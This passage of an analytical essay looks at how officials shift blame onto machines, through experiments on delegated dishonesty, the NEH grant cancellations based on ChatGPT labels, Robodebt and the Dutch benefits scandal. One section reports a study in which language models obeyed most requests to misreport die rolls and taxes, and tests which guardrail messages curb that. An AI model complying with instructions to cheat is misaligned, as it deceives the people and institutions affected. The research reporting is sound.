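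Using a spokesperson can also backfire. Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame?*, had either the decision maker or a spokesperson announce how the decision maker had divided the money. When shifting blame was possible, receivers punished both people more often and more heavily for an unfair division if the spokesperson announced it. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to the spokespersons' style of delivery.

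### Giving instructions to a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments testing whether people are more willing to cheat when they delegate to machines.

Most of these experiments use a die-roll task. Participants saw ten die rolls on a computer screen, reported each number, and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, totaling 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The stakes are small, but earlier research found that cheating in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

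In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to report them. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. The others used one of three methods:

- **Explicit rules.** The participant specified which number the program should report for each of the six possible rolls. About 75 per cent were honest.
- **Training data.** The participant chose one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated, or always six. About 50 per cent chose the honest set.
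- **A goal.** The participant set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction lets them cheat without having to do so. Moving a dial towards profit earns the same money as writing a rule that turns a 2 into a 6, but doesn't require a person to spell out the lie. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. When the researchers asked participants about guilt and other feelings, they found no clear pattern.

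The figure for the dial counts participants as partial cheats if they moved it even one position away from full accuracy, including any who only meant to compromise between two goals that both sounded reasonable. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the numbers reported instead of these categories, and also when they relabelled the ends of the dial to refer only to profit. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, adds that between a third and a half of the people who cheated with the dial cheated as much as they could.

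The second study had 801 participants, and those offered a program could still report the rolls themselves. About half of them delegated, whichever method they were offered, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more to do so when the method was vague. Those who delegated were about as honest as people in the first study who had used the same method. This suggests that participants did not delegate in order to cheat, but many who delegated by a vague method did cheat.

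Another experiment comes closer to testing deliberate evasion. Participants chose an agent after seeing how human and machine agents had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. An official who buys a screening program because of whom it tends to reject is making a similar choice.

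Köbis and colleagues also asked 390 participants to write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules, and there was no clear evidence that people asked the chatbot to cheat more than the human agent.

Köbis and colleagues repeated this with a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with a 35 per cent tax going to the Red Cross. Here people did ask machines to cheat slightly more than human agents. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0 per cent. The researchers point out that even two percentage points would matter to a tax authority.

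Nobody in the experiments used a dial to instruct a human agent, so we don't know whether people would have cheated just as much that way. The results therefore don't show that vagueness is a special danger of machines. A minister can also give a civil servant a vague goal and avoid asking how they will meet it. Köbis and colleagues argue that machines allow more kinds of vague instruction and make delegation so easy that people will do more of it.

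### Whether the agent obeys

A person who delegates wrongdoing also needs the agent to cooperate. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as agents in the die-roll task, with a bonus for following instructions. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. When told to cheat fully, 42 per cent of the human agents complied, while GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time. Many of the human agents gave up money to report the rolls honestly.

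When asked to declare no income in the tax game, 26 per cent of human agents and 61 per cent of machine agents fully complied. The same share of each, 35 per cent, declared all the income. Most of the other human agents declared part of it. In that task, then, people's reluctance mostly reduced how much income they hid and did not make them more likely than machines to declare it all.

This gives some support to Schmitz and Bryson's worry about replacing officials who can object.

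Köbis and colleagues then tried to make the models refuse. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Without added safeguards, Llama obeyed 79 per cent of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and the other three obeyed 98 per cent. The researchers then added one of three messages: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each message either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request.

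GPT-4 mostly became honest with any of the messages. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the flat prohibition came at the end of the request. Developers have since replaced all four models, so these results may not hold for current ones.

It matters for government where the successful message appears. A person who wants the machine to cheat won't add "you are not permitted to cheat" to their own request, so somebody else has to control that part of the system.

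### Taking advice for protection

An official can share responsibility for a decision without fully handing it over, by taking advice and pointing to the adviser if things go wrong. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested this in *Managerial advice-taking* with 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Each manager predicted sales of walking aids with a recommendation from either a marketing expert or an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the recommendation bad, so a manager who cared about accuracy should have changed it.

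Managers had to write a justification if their forecast was more than 10 per cent off, but some were told in advance that they would be excused if they left the recommendation unchanged. With a human adviser, this offer led managers to stay closer to the recommendation. They changed it by 2.76 per cent on average with the protection and 5.05 per cent without it. With an AI adviser, they changed it by 5.99 per cent with the protection and 5.18 per cent without it.

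Managers take advice partly to reduce their own responsibility, but in this experiment they mainly used human advisers for this. The exception was managers who felt comfortable interacting with AI. Aschauer and colleagues treat this comfort as a sign that the managers found the AI socially competent. When they could blame the AI, these managers changed its recommendation by 4.48 per cent, compared with 6.85 per cent among the less comfortable ones. The evidence is thin because only 33 managers had an AI adviser they could blame, and because the overall difference between human and AI advisers narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, it suggests that managers may find it easier to shift blame to a chatbot that converses well than to a plain forecasting program.

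### Whether observers blame the delegator less

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that a machine can reduce punishment. In the experiment, 149 participants at a German university solved logic puzzles. Each then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. The agent was another participant for some and, for others, an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The affected participant could raise or lower the decider's pay by up to four euros.

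People still rewarded deciders after a failure, and they gave more to those who had delegated to a machine. Deciders who had relied on their own wrong answer got an average of 8.53 units, while those whose machine had failed got 12.96, a statistically significant difference. In the group with human agents, deciders got 7.29 units for their own failures and 8.26 for their agents' failures, which was not a significant difference.

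Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may offer an easier escape from punishment than people do, which goes a little beyond their evidence. They analyzed the two groups separately and did not test whether the machine's advantage of 4.43 units was reliably larger than the human agent's 0.97. The machine's advantage was also small, at 44 cents, or about a sixth of the typical variation in rewards.

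The participants did not try to exploit this advantage. Of those who could delegate to a machine, 56 per cent did, compared with 46 per cent of those who could delegate to a person, and the difference could easily be due to chance. People mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. But Bartling and Fischbacher's players delegated more as they gained experience, so people who make such decisions regularly might learn to delegate more to machines.

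*The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information on citizens' blame* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) reports survey experiments that asked 1,098 Chinese citizens about errors by government authorities. Respondents blamed the authorities less when AI had made the decision or helped with it. They blamed the authorities more when they learned how deserving the victims were, so an official who wants to avoid blame also has a reason to keep the victims' stories from the public.

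The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) describes experiments on biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held the human decision maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these areas. But advice from a person reduced perceived responsibility by about as much.

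Experiments on a judge's decision found no such protection. American participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. The judge had decided alone, or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. In the first study, which combined two samples totaling 2,765 people, participants blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm about 9 points more on a 100-point scale than one who had decided alone. They blamed a judge who had ignored the algorithm's advice to imprison the driver about 6 points more. A second study with 1,423 people found no significant difference in either case.

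Participants also blamed the algorithm, but this did not make them blame the judge less. Many seemed to think that a judge who follows a program has failed to do the job, and one commented that judges "hold the office".

In a Dutch survey experiment with 2,483 people, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*) found that participants held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. Participants assigned more responsibility when the organisation had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had. A public body might therefore avoid some responsibility by blaming a contractor, but little by blaming the software.

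Working with a machine sometimes increases the blame a person receives. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a colleague or an AI system. An audit then found that the team had discriminated against applicants, falsified their financial details or made some other error, but it didn't show which member was at fault. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two.

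The employee got 7 to 14 more points out of 100 when the partner was an AI system. This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the employee, though people usually like to shift blame away from themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues think the employee got more points because people see AI as less free to act than a human colleague. In one experiment, participants' ratings of each partner's autonomy accounted for part of the effect.

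An effect that makes junior staff look more responsible harms anyone who has to work with a faulty system they did not choose, and a senior official could benefit from it. Participants could not blame the manager who had paired the employee with the partner, because the slider only let them divide responsibility between those two.

### Why the results differ

| Experiments | Who got the blame | Comparison | Result when AI was involved |
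|---|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues, Germany, 149 people | Person who chose to delegate a puzzle | Failing by oneself | 4.43 units more reward, out of a possible 40 |
| Tao and colleagues, China, 1,098 people | Government authorities | Human error | Less blame |
| MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy | Biased human decision maker | Deciding without AI | Less responsibility, about the same as with human advice |
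| Judge's sentencing decision, US, 2,765 and 1,423 people | Judge | Deciding alone | Up to 9 points more blame out of 100, then no significant difference |
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues, Netherlands, 2,483 people | Public organisation | Discrimination by staff | No less responsibility |
| Nyilasy and colleagues, English-speaking participants, 1,801 people | Bank employee | Working with a human colleague | 7 to 14 points more responsibility out of 100 |

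Some of these results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different comparisons. People could blame someone who uses a machine less than someone who acts alone, but more than someone who works with a colleague. Bartling and Fischbacher found this pattern with their die, which reduced A's punishment, but by less than a human delegate did. Nyilasy and colleagues' results are compatible with it, but their study did not include an employee who worked alone.

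This doesn't explain why people blamed the judge at least as much for using an algorithm as for deciding alone. The type of decision probably matters. Nobody has a duty to solve a logic puzzle personally, and a participant who is bad at puzzles helps the affected person by using a better solver. But judges are appointed or elected to use their own judgement. If this is the reason, an official would find it easier to blame software for a clerical error than for a decision that the law assigns to them personally.

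The studies also differed in the kind of wrong involved, since failing at a puzzle is an honest mistake, whereas discrimination breaks a moral norm. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. In three experiments with 628 people, participants mainly blamed whichever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In the third experiment, blaming one also reduced blame for the other. Participants blamed both in the judge's case, but there the judge had made the final decision and the algorithm had only advised.

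Choice is another likely factor. The participants in Feier and colleagues' experiment decided whether to delegate, while the bank employee simply worked with an AI system. Feier and colleagues found that people who chose to delegate got less blame, even though they could have done otherwise. But none of these experiments varied only whether the person had a choice. Testing that would require comparing an official who bought a program with one whose superiors imposed it, while keeping everything else the same.

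Blaming a judge on a survey is also different from punishing the judge, because it has no consequences for the respondent or the judge. In the American experiments, the small increase in blame did not make people less likely to vote for the judge, which is the consequence an elected official would care about most. Feier and colleagues measured punishment with real money, but in a setting very different from politics.

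The Chinese and Dutch results may differ because one survey covered administrative errors and the other covered discrimination. Nobody has run the same scenario in both countries, so it is unclear whether the political system or attitudes towards technology also play a part.

Most of these experiments leave out the excuse, which is the most important step in disowning a political act. The participants who delegated puzzles did not have to defend themselves, and the bank employees never publicly blamed the computer. An excuse might direct attention to the machine, or it might annoy people, as the spokespersons did in Garofalo and Rott's experiment.

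People seem willing to blame a machine. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments with 200 people each, using real bail cases from Florida. Participants blamed AI and human agents about equally for the same decisions, although they thought humans had more of a duty to make sure the task went well. They also expected both to justify their decisions. An official who uses a program to avoid responsibility could not meet that expectation by just repeating the program's score.

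### When deflecting blame pays

How much blame must shift to a machine before an act is worthwhile for an official depends on what else the official stands to gain or lose. In an invented example, an act gains an official 10 points and has a 0.5 probability of being exposed. If the official gets all the blame, exposure means a loss of 30 points. The expected loss is 0.5 × 30 = 15, which is more than the gain. If half the blame goes to a machine, the loss from exposure falls to 15 and the expected loss to 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, which is less than the gain.

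More generally, let *s* be the share of the blame that stays with the official. The act pays if

gain > probability of exposure × *s* × full cost.

In this example, the act brings a net gain if 10 > 15*s*, which means *s* must be below two thirds. Only a little over a third of the blame has to shift to the machine.

The experiments give a rough idea of whether that is realistic. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, a player who delegated to another person kept about 31 per cent of the punishment. With these invented numbers, an official who kept the same share would have an expected loss of about 4.6. A player who delegated to a die kept about 64 per cent, which gives an expected loss of 9.6, so the act would barely be worthwhile. An official in the position of the American judge would keep all the blame and still have an expected loss of 15. We can't infer what a minister would face from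 results with students in Zurich, but they show that escaping part of the blame can be enough to make such an act worthwhile.

Delegation can also change the probability of exposure. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. If stored instructions and logs raised that probability from 0.5 to 0.7, an official who shifted half the blame would have an expected cost of 0.7 × 15 = 10.5, which would now exceed the benefit of the act.

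Penalties that don't depend on blame have a similar effect. Suppose 12 of the 30 is compensation that a court would order the official to pay, whatever the public thought of the machine. Shifting half the blame would then halve only the other 18, to 9. With the original probability of exposure, the expected penalty would be 0.5 × (12 + 9) = 10.5, again more than the official gains.

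## Grants and visas: political screening attributed to AI

Officials who delegate to a machine may leave a record of their instructions, and in one American case that record reached a court. In early April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants to scholars, museums and other organisations, worth over $100 million in total. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had used ChatGPT to label the projects. When grantees sued, government lawyers suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the labels. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected that argument on May 7, 2026, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), after piecing together what happened from emails, spreadsheets and testimony.

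### How DOGE chose the grants

The criterion came from the White House. On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) or environmental justice as far as the law allowed. In a second order, he told them to stop funding "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) then reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021, when Joe Biden took office. They rated each one high, medium, low or "not applicable" according to how far it involved these subjects, but cancelled none at this stage.

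On March 12, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the NEH's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or reviewed a humanities project before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and had made lists of "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The two men started from the staff's ratings and added grants of their own. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that they later made clear they were targeting any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it related to DEI.

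Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". For each grant, he pasted in the short description from the NEH's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer of less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." and followed by a brief explanation. Fox didn't define DEI for ChatGPT, and admitted that he was unsure how it interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications or the NEH's assessments of them.

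Some of the answers were odd. ChatGPT classed the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, as DEI because the work would celebrate the period's architecture and culture. An edition of laws inscribed in ancient Rome counted as DEI because it would help people understand Roman history and law. So did a plan to digitise old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, because it would share "valuable cultural heritage".

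McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and the wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers. Fox had asked whether each project related to DEI "at all", and almost any humanities project has something to do with somebody's culture. ChatGPT did sometimes answer "No", as it did for a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would discuss war literature, but it answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about the service of Chinese American veterans.

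Fox copied the explanations word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". He then merged ChatGPT's answers with the NEH staff's ratings to produce the final lists.

McMahon counts 1,057 grants that the government identified as related to DEI and cancelled for that reason alone. The final lists combined two sources, so ChatGPT may have picked out a different number by itself. DOGE also cancelled several hundred grants without marking them as DEI. Its lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, most of them for archival work such as editing the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

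So few grants survived that a "No" from ChatGPT can't have given a grant much protection. ChatGPT probably had less influence on which grants survived than the later argument about it suggests. DOGE was going to cancel nearly all the grants from the Biden years, and ChatGPT mainly added a written reason for each cancellation.

### The acting chairman's signature

Congress gave authority over NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, who must take advice from a council of 26 private citizens before awarding most grants. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman in early 2025, received the lists with their "DEI Rationale" column, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the explanations.

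On March 31, Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that neither the White House nor its budget office had applied such pressure, and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. On April 1, McDonald objected to part of the list, telling Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the stated rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. But he added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice.

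Fox then sent the cancellation notices from an email address outside the NEH, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. McDonald had allowed DOGE to use his name but had not typed it himself. According to one version of the notice, the grantees' projects no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and the NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. Grantees could contact McDonald only with urgent questions.

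At this point the officials were hiding behind a person, McDonald. A grantee who complained to him would have reached someone who had already failed to save grants he thought DOGE had mislabelled. This was a weak accountability sink, because some NEH staff told grantees plainly that DOGE had made the decision.

McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", and the government maintained this throughout the case, but McMahon did not believe it. McDonald couldn't explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others, and he agreed that several of the ChatGPT explanations lawyers showed him made no sense. McMahon called his name on the letters "a fig leaf", a case of human approval without real control.

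### Blaming ChatGPT in court

ChatGPT's role came out only because the grantees sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the full record of the decision, but none showed how the grants had been selected. In December 2025, McMahon ordered it to search properly. It then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the first evidence that Fox had used ChatGPT.

When McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations in July 2025, she thought the grantees were likely to win on free speech but had not yet shown that DOGE lacked the authority to act. The new evidence allowed her to rule for them on both points by May 2026.

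According to McMahon, the government argued that there was no real constitutional problem because any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's work, not the government's. In the passage she cites from its brief, the lawyers made the milder claim that Fox had "only used ChatGPT" to bring out how a grant might relate to DEI and to inform the rationale. But even this version understates Fox's role.

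McMahon answered that DOGE's staff had chosen the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion, and had then adopted the results as their own. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name any grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. He also defended its answers in sworn testimony. One cancelled grant was for a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour, and Fox said it was DEI because it focused on Jewish culture and on the voices of women in that culture.

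She compared the excuse to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and to what lawyers might say after filing briefs full of court cases that AI had invented. Courts punish those lawyers anyway. Later in the opinion, she wrote more generally that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications as part of its official actions, they are the government's own under the Constitution.

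This was an easy case because Fox put the objectionable criterion into the question himself, so it hardly mattered how ChatGPT arrived at its answers. Suppose an agency instead asked the software a neutral question, such as which projects were over budget, and it disproportionately picked projects about one religion. The agency would still have adopted the results, so McMahon's general statement would seem to apply. But grantees would find it much harder to prove that officials had cancelled their projects because of religion. McMahon's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and the government has appealed.

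### The grounds for the ruling

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds, which depend on the AI to very different degrees. Rejecting the government's defence about ChatGPT was only one step towards that judgment.

The first ground is that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel NEH grants. Congress had given it none, and the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was purely advisory. This ground does not depend on the use of AI, because the cancellations would have been just as unlawful if Fox had carefully read every application.

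On free speech, she held that NEH grants pay for private people to express their own ideas, so the government may not withdraw them because it dislikes those ideas. ChatGPT's labels were part of the evidence that the government had done this. She also found that DOGE had unlawfully penalised grants for their association with the Biden administration. The grantees did not need evidence about AI to prove that. On the day he met the NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh had sent McDonald a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants".

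ChatGPT mattered most to the third ground, equal protection, which limits the government's power to treat people differently because of race, religion, sex or similar characteristics. In hundreds of cases, the only reason ChatGPT gave for a "Yes" was that a project concerned a particular group. One cancelled grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black Americans during Reconstruction. ChatGPT's reason was that the film dealt with an event that had significantly affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed with that answer in his testimony, saying that the film was "focused on a singular race".

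### Why the prompt made motive easier to prove

Fox had to put his criterion into words to use ChatGPT. Someone reading a thousand grant descriptions without it could reject each one for a different reason and never write the reasons down. Fox asked about DEI, not about a project's quality or whether the grantee had kept to the terms of the award. McMahon concluded that such a question could only serve to identify viewpoints that the government wanted to suppress.

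The prompt was also the same every time. The government argued that the court would have to examine each grant to see whether it was really about DEI. McMahon replied that this didn't matter, because officials had put all the grants through a common process and cancelled those labelled as DEI, whether or not the label was accurate. The common process helped the grantees sue as a group, which would have been harder if dozens of officials had each used their own judgement.

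Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald used the messaging app Signal as well as email. Signal can delete messages automatically, and some of theirs were gone by the time of the lawsuit. The grantees asked the court to penalise the government for the missing messages. McMahon refused, partly because the emails and spreadsheets had already proved the grantees' case. If Fox had asked a colleague the same question on Signal, that message might have been deleted too.

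The government accepted that it had cancelled grants because of their perceived relation to DEI, and DOGE had announced this on X, so the prompt was not the only proof of motive. A more careful official could have asked ChatGPT whether each project "fits the agency's priorities", which would have revealed much less about the motive.

### The administration's own defence

The government mainly defended the policy as legitimate. Its lawyers argued that the cancellations carried out the president's orders and served the goals of an elected administration, including rewarding merit, ending preferential treatment and cutting wasteful spending. They also relied on Supreme Court decisions that allow the government to pay for some activities and not others, since declining to fund a book isn't the same as banning it.

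McMahon accepted part of this, writing that a new administration may set different priorities for future grants as long as it stays within the law. But the NEH had already awarded these grants, and Congress had told the agency to support work reflecting the diversity of American culture, including that of minority and tribal communities. DOGE had treated those subjects as reasons to cancel grants. She also found no evidence that anyone had compared the merit of different projects.

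This defence is hard to reconcile with blaming ChatGPT. If voters had chosen the policy of cancelling DEI grants, the administration had no need to disown the labels used to carry it out. It didn't disown them in public. In May 2025, DOGE posted on X that it had cancelled the grants, claimed savings of $163 million and promised that future awards would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". The administration wanted credit from its supporters, and its lawyers pointed to the software only when they had to answer a constitutional claim. The case is therefore evidence of an attempt to avoid legal responsibility, but it offers little evidence on whether blaming an AI system reduces public anger.

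### The appeal and the money

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices and barred it from relying on them to spend the money on anything else. She did not order it to pay the grantees immediately, because a claim for money owed under a grant agreement may belong in a different court.

The National Endowment for the Humanities told grantees in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026), published on June 17, that it was reinstating the awards to comply with the order. The government appealed to the Second Circuit on July 6, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. On August 5, McMahon ordered that 2.5 per cent of the grant money be set aside in case the grantees' lawyers were entitled to a share, though the lawyers had asked for 15 per cent. She was concerned that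 the money would otherwise be gone once the government had distributed it, so she evidently expected grantees to be paid during the appeal. The Clearinghouse does not say how much they have received, and in August it still listed the case as ongoing.

### "Catch and Revoke"

DOGE used an AI system without telling the people affected, but senior officials told the press about the State Department's plan to use AI to screen student visa holders. In March 2025, Axios reported that the department was starting a programme called "Catch and Revoke" to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. The officials said it would include AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts.

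Over the following weeks, immigration officers arrested several students and academics who had taken part in pro-Palestinian activism. One was Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written an opinion article in the student newspaper. Observers could naturally have assumed that software had identified them.

The American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association sued, and Judge William Young held a trial in Boston in July 2025. Peter Hatch, an intelligence official in the Department of Homeland Security, testified about how his office had chosen people to investigate. He described a "tiger team" of analysts who wrote reports on individuals connected with the protests. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website with profiles of more than 5,000 people it accused of hatred towards Israel or Jews. Hatch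 said that his analysts checked the information themselves and sent the State Department between 100 and 200 reports.

In Hatch's account, people outside the government compiled most of the names, analysts investigated them, and State Department officials decided what to do. Secretary of State Marco Rubio himself decided the cases of permanent residents such as Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University graduate. Hatch's testimony shows that the government could find people to deport without the AI reviews the State Department had announced. It doesn't rule out that the department also ran those reviews, because Hatch could speak only for his own office.

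Young ruled in September 2025 that Rubio and Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had worked with their subordinates to target non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech, in violation of the First Amendment. He held the officials responsible for the decisions and did not attribute them to software. In January 2026 he ordered a remedy for non-citizen members of the two associations. If the government changes a member's immigration status, the court will presume retaliation unless the government shows otherwise.

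Announcing an AI programme may have had effects regardless of what the software did. A review of tens of thousands of accounts sounds more systematic than a list taken from an anonymous website, and students who believe that a machine is reading all their posts may stop posting. The announcement could also have led critics to examine the software instead of the people responsible. Someone trying to contest Öztürk's arrest would have learned much more from finding out who had put her name forward and which official had approved the revocation than from a language model's error rate.

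## Policy choices described as computer errors

Officials attributed their choices to software long before language models could give them reasons. In most of the best-known cases, the software did something simple, such as dividing a year's income by 26. Ministers or managers had chosen the rule, but when it did harm, officials described the harm to the public as the work of a system or an algorithm.

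### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people who had received welfare payments, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The scheme became known as Robodebt.

Robodebt relied on *income averaging*. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only an annual total. The software spread that total evenly over the year and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported. The government treated the difference as evidence of an overpayment, as the social policy professor Peter Whiteford explains in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

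In a hypothetical case, a shop worker earns A$26,000 in six months, loses the job, and truthfully reports no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging the earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the worker appears to have been overpaid 0.5 × A$900 = A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, but actually owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for somebody whose pay never changes, but people usually claim benefits because their pay has changed.

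The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the Department of Human Services had developed the proposal to use averaging. The Minister for Social Services, then Scott Morrison, put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, although government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging had no proper legal basis. The software worked as its designers intended, so it would have been false to call the result a computer error.

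Ministers did not at first describe Robodebt as a computer error. In January 2017 Alan Tudge, the minister then in charge, said that the system was working. This is closer to presenting a process as fit for the job, the third condition of agency laundering, than to disowning a mistake. The nickname "robo-debt" may have helped the government a little, since it sounds like something a robot did. Bill Browne objects to that idea in *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (The Point, 2026), writing that humans decided on Robodebt and automated data-matching made it possible.

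The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet it ran for almost three more years, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled against income averaging. But each ruling cancelled only one person's debt, and the department did not appeal. An appeal could have produced a published decision on the method itself. According to *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023), the tribunal corrected 0.05 per cent of errors. The tribunal was in effect part of an accountability sink, because it could cancel a debt but not the rule behind it.

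Lawsuits ended the scheme. The government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone in November 2019, when it faced a test case in the Federal Court, and it settled a class action in 2020. SBS News reports that about 45 per cent of the people compensated received less than A$100. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day the commission's report was released. The commission referred people for civil and criminal action in a sealed chapter, so the public did not learn their names, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also recommended changing the law so that the public service could discipline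 former agency heads, who could otherwise escape that kind of penalty by leaving.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often for whole years. Software helped choose whom to investigate, but a separate rule determined how much parents had to repay. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority took back the entire benefit, not just the unproven part. The rule came from the authority's reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019.

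From 2013 the authority also used a risk model that scored applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The national data protection regulator ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Unlike Robodebt's averaging, the model learned from past cases, so it is closer to what people now call AI.

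Still, an algorithm did not cause the scandal. Fraud teams had investigated all the customers of some childcare agencies together, without a risk score, and the all-or-nothing rule would also have ruined a family that staff had picked by hand. Politicians had also demanded tougher action on benefit fraud. The parliamentary inquiry's December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts.

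The government resigned in January 2021, after parents and their lawyer had fought for years, the national ombudsman had published a critical report in 2017, and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws had worked with two persistent members of parliament to get documents out of the ministry. The resignation was a clear case of political accountability without proof of personal guilt, but its effects were short-lived. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first in the election two months later, and he formed another government.

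### Breast screening and exam grades in England

In May 2018 the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told parliament that "a computer algorithm failure" had caused about 450,000 women in England to miss breast screening, and that as many as 270 might have had their lives shortened. In an essay for UnHerd, Jamie Bartlett treats this as an early example of a politician using an algorithm as an excuse, and predicts that every politician will do the same by the 2030s.

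The independent review that reported in December 2018 found that the main problem was confusion over when women should receive their last invitation. A 2013 specification promised screening up to a woman's 71st birthday, but the programme had long operated on a different understanding. When analysts compared the invitations with the specification, a software fault seemed to have caused women to be missed. Some women had not received an invitation they were due, but far fewer than Hunt had announced, and the failure was largely one of policy and management.

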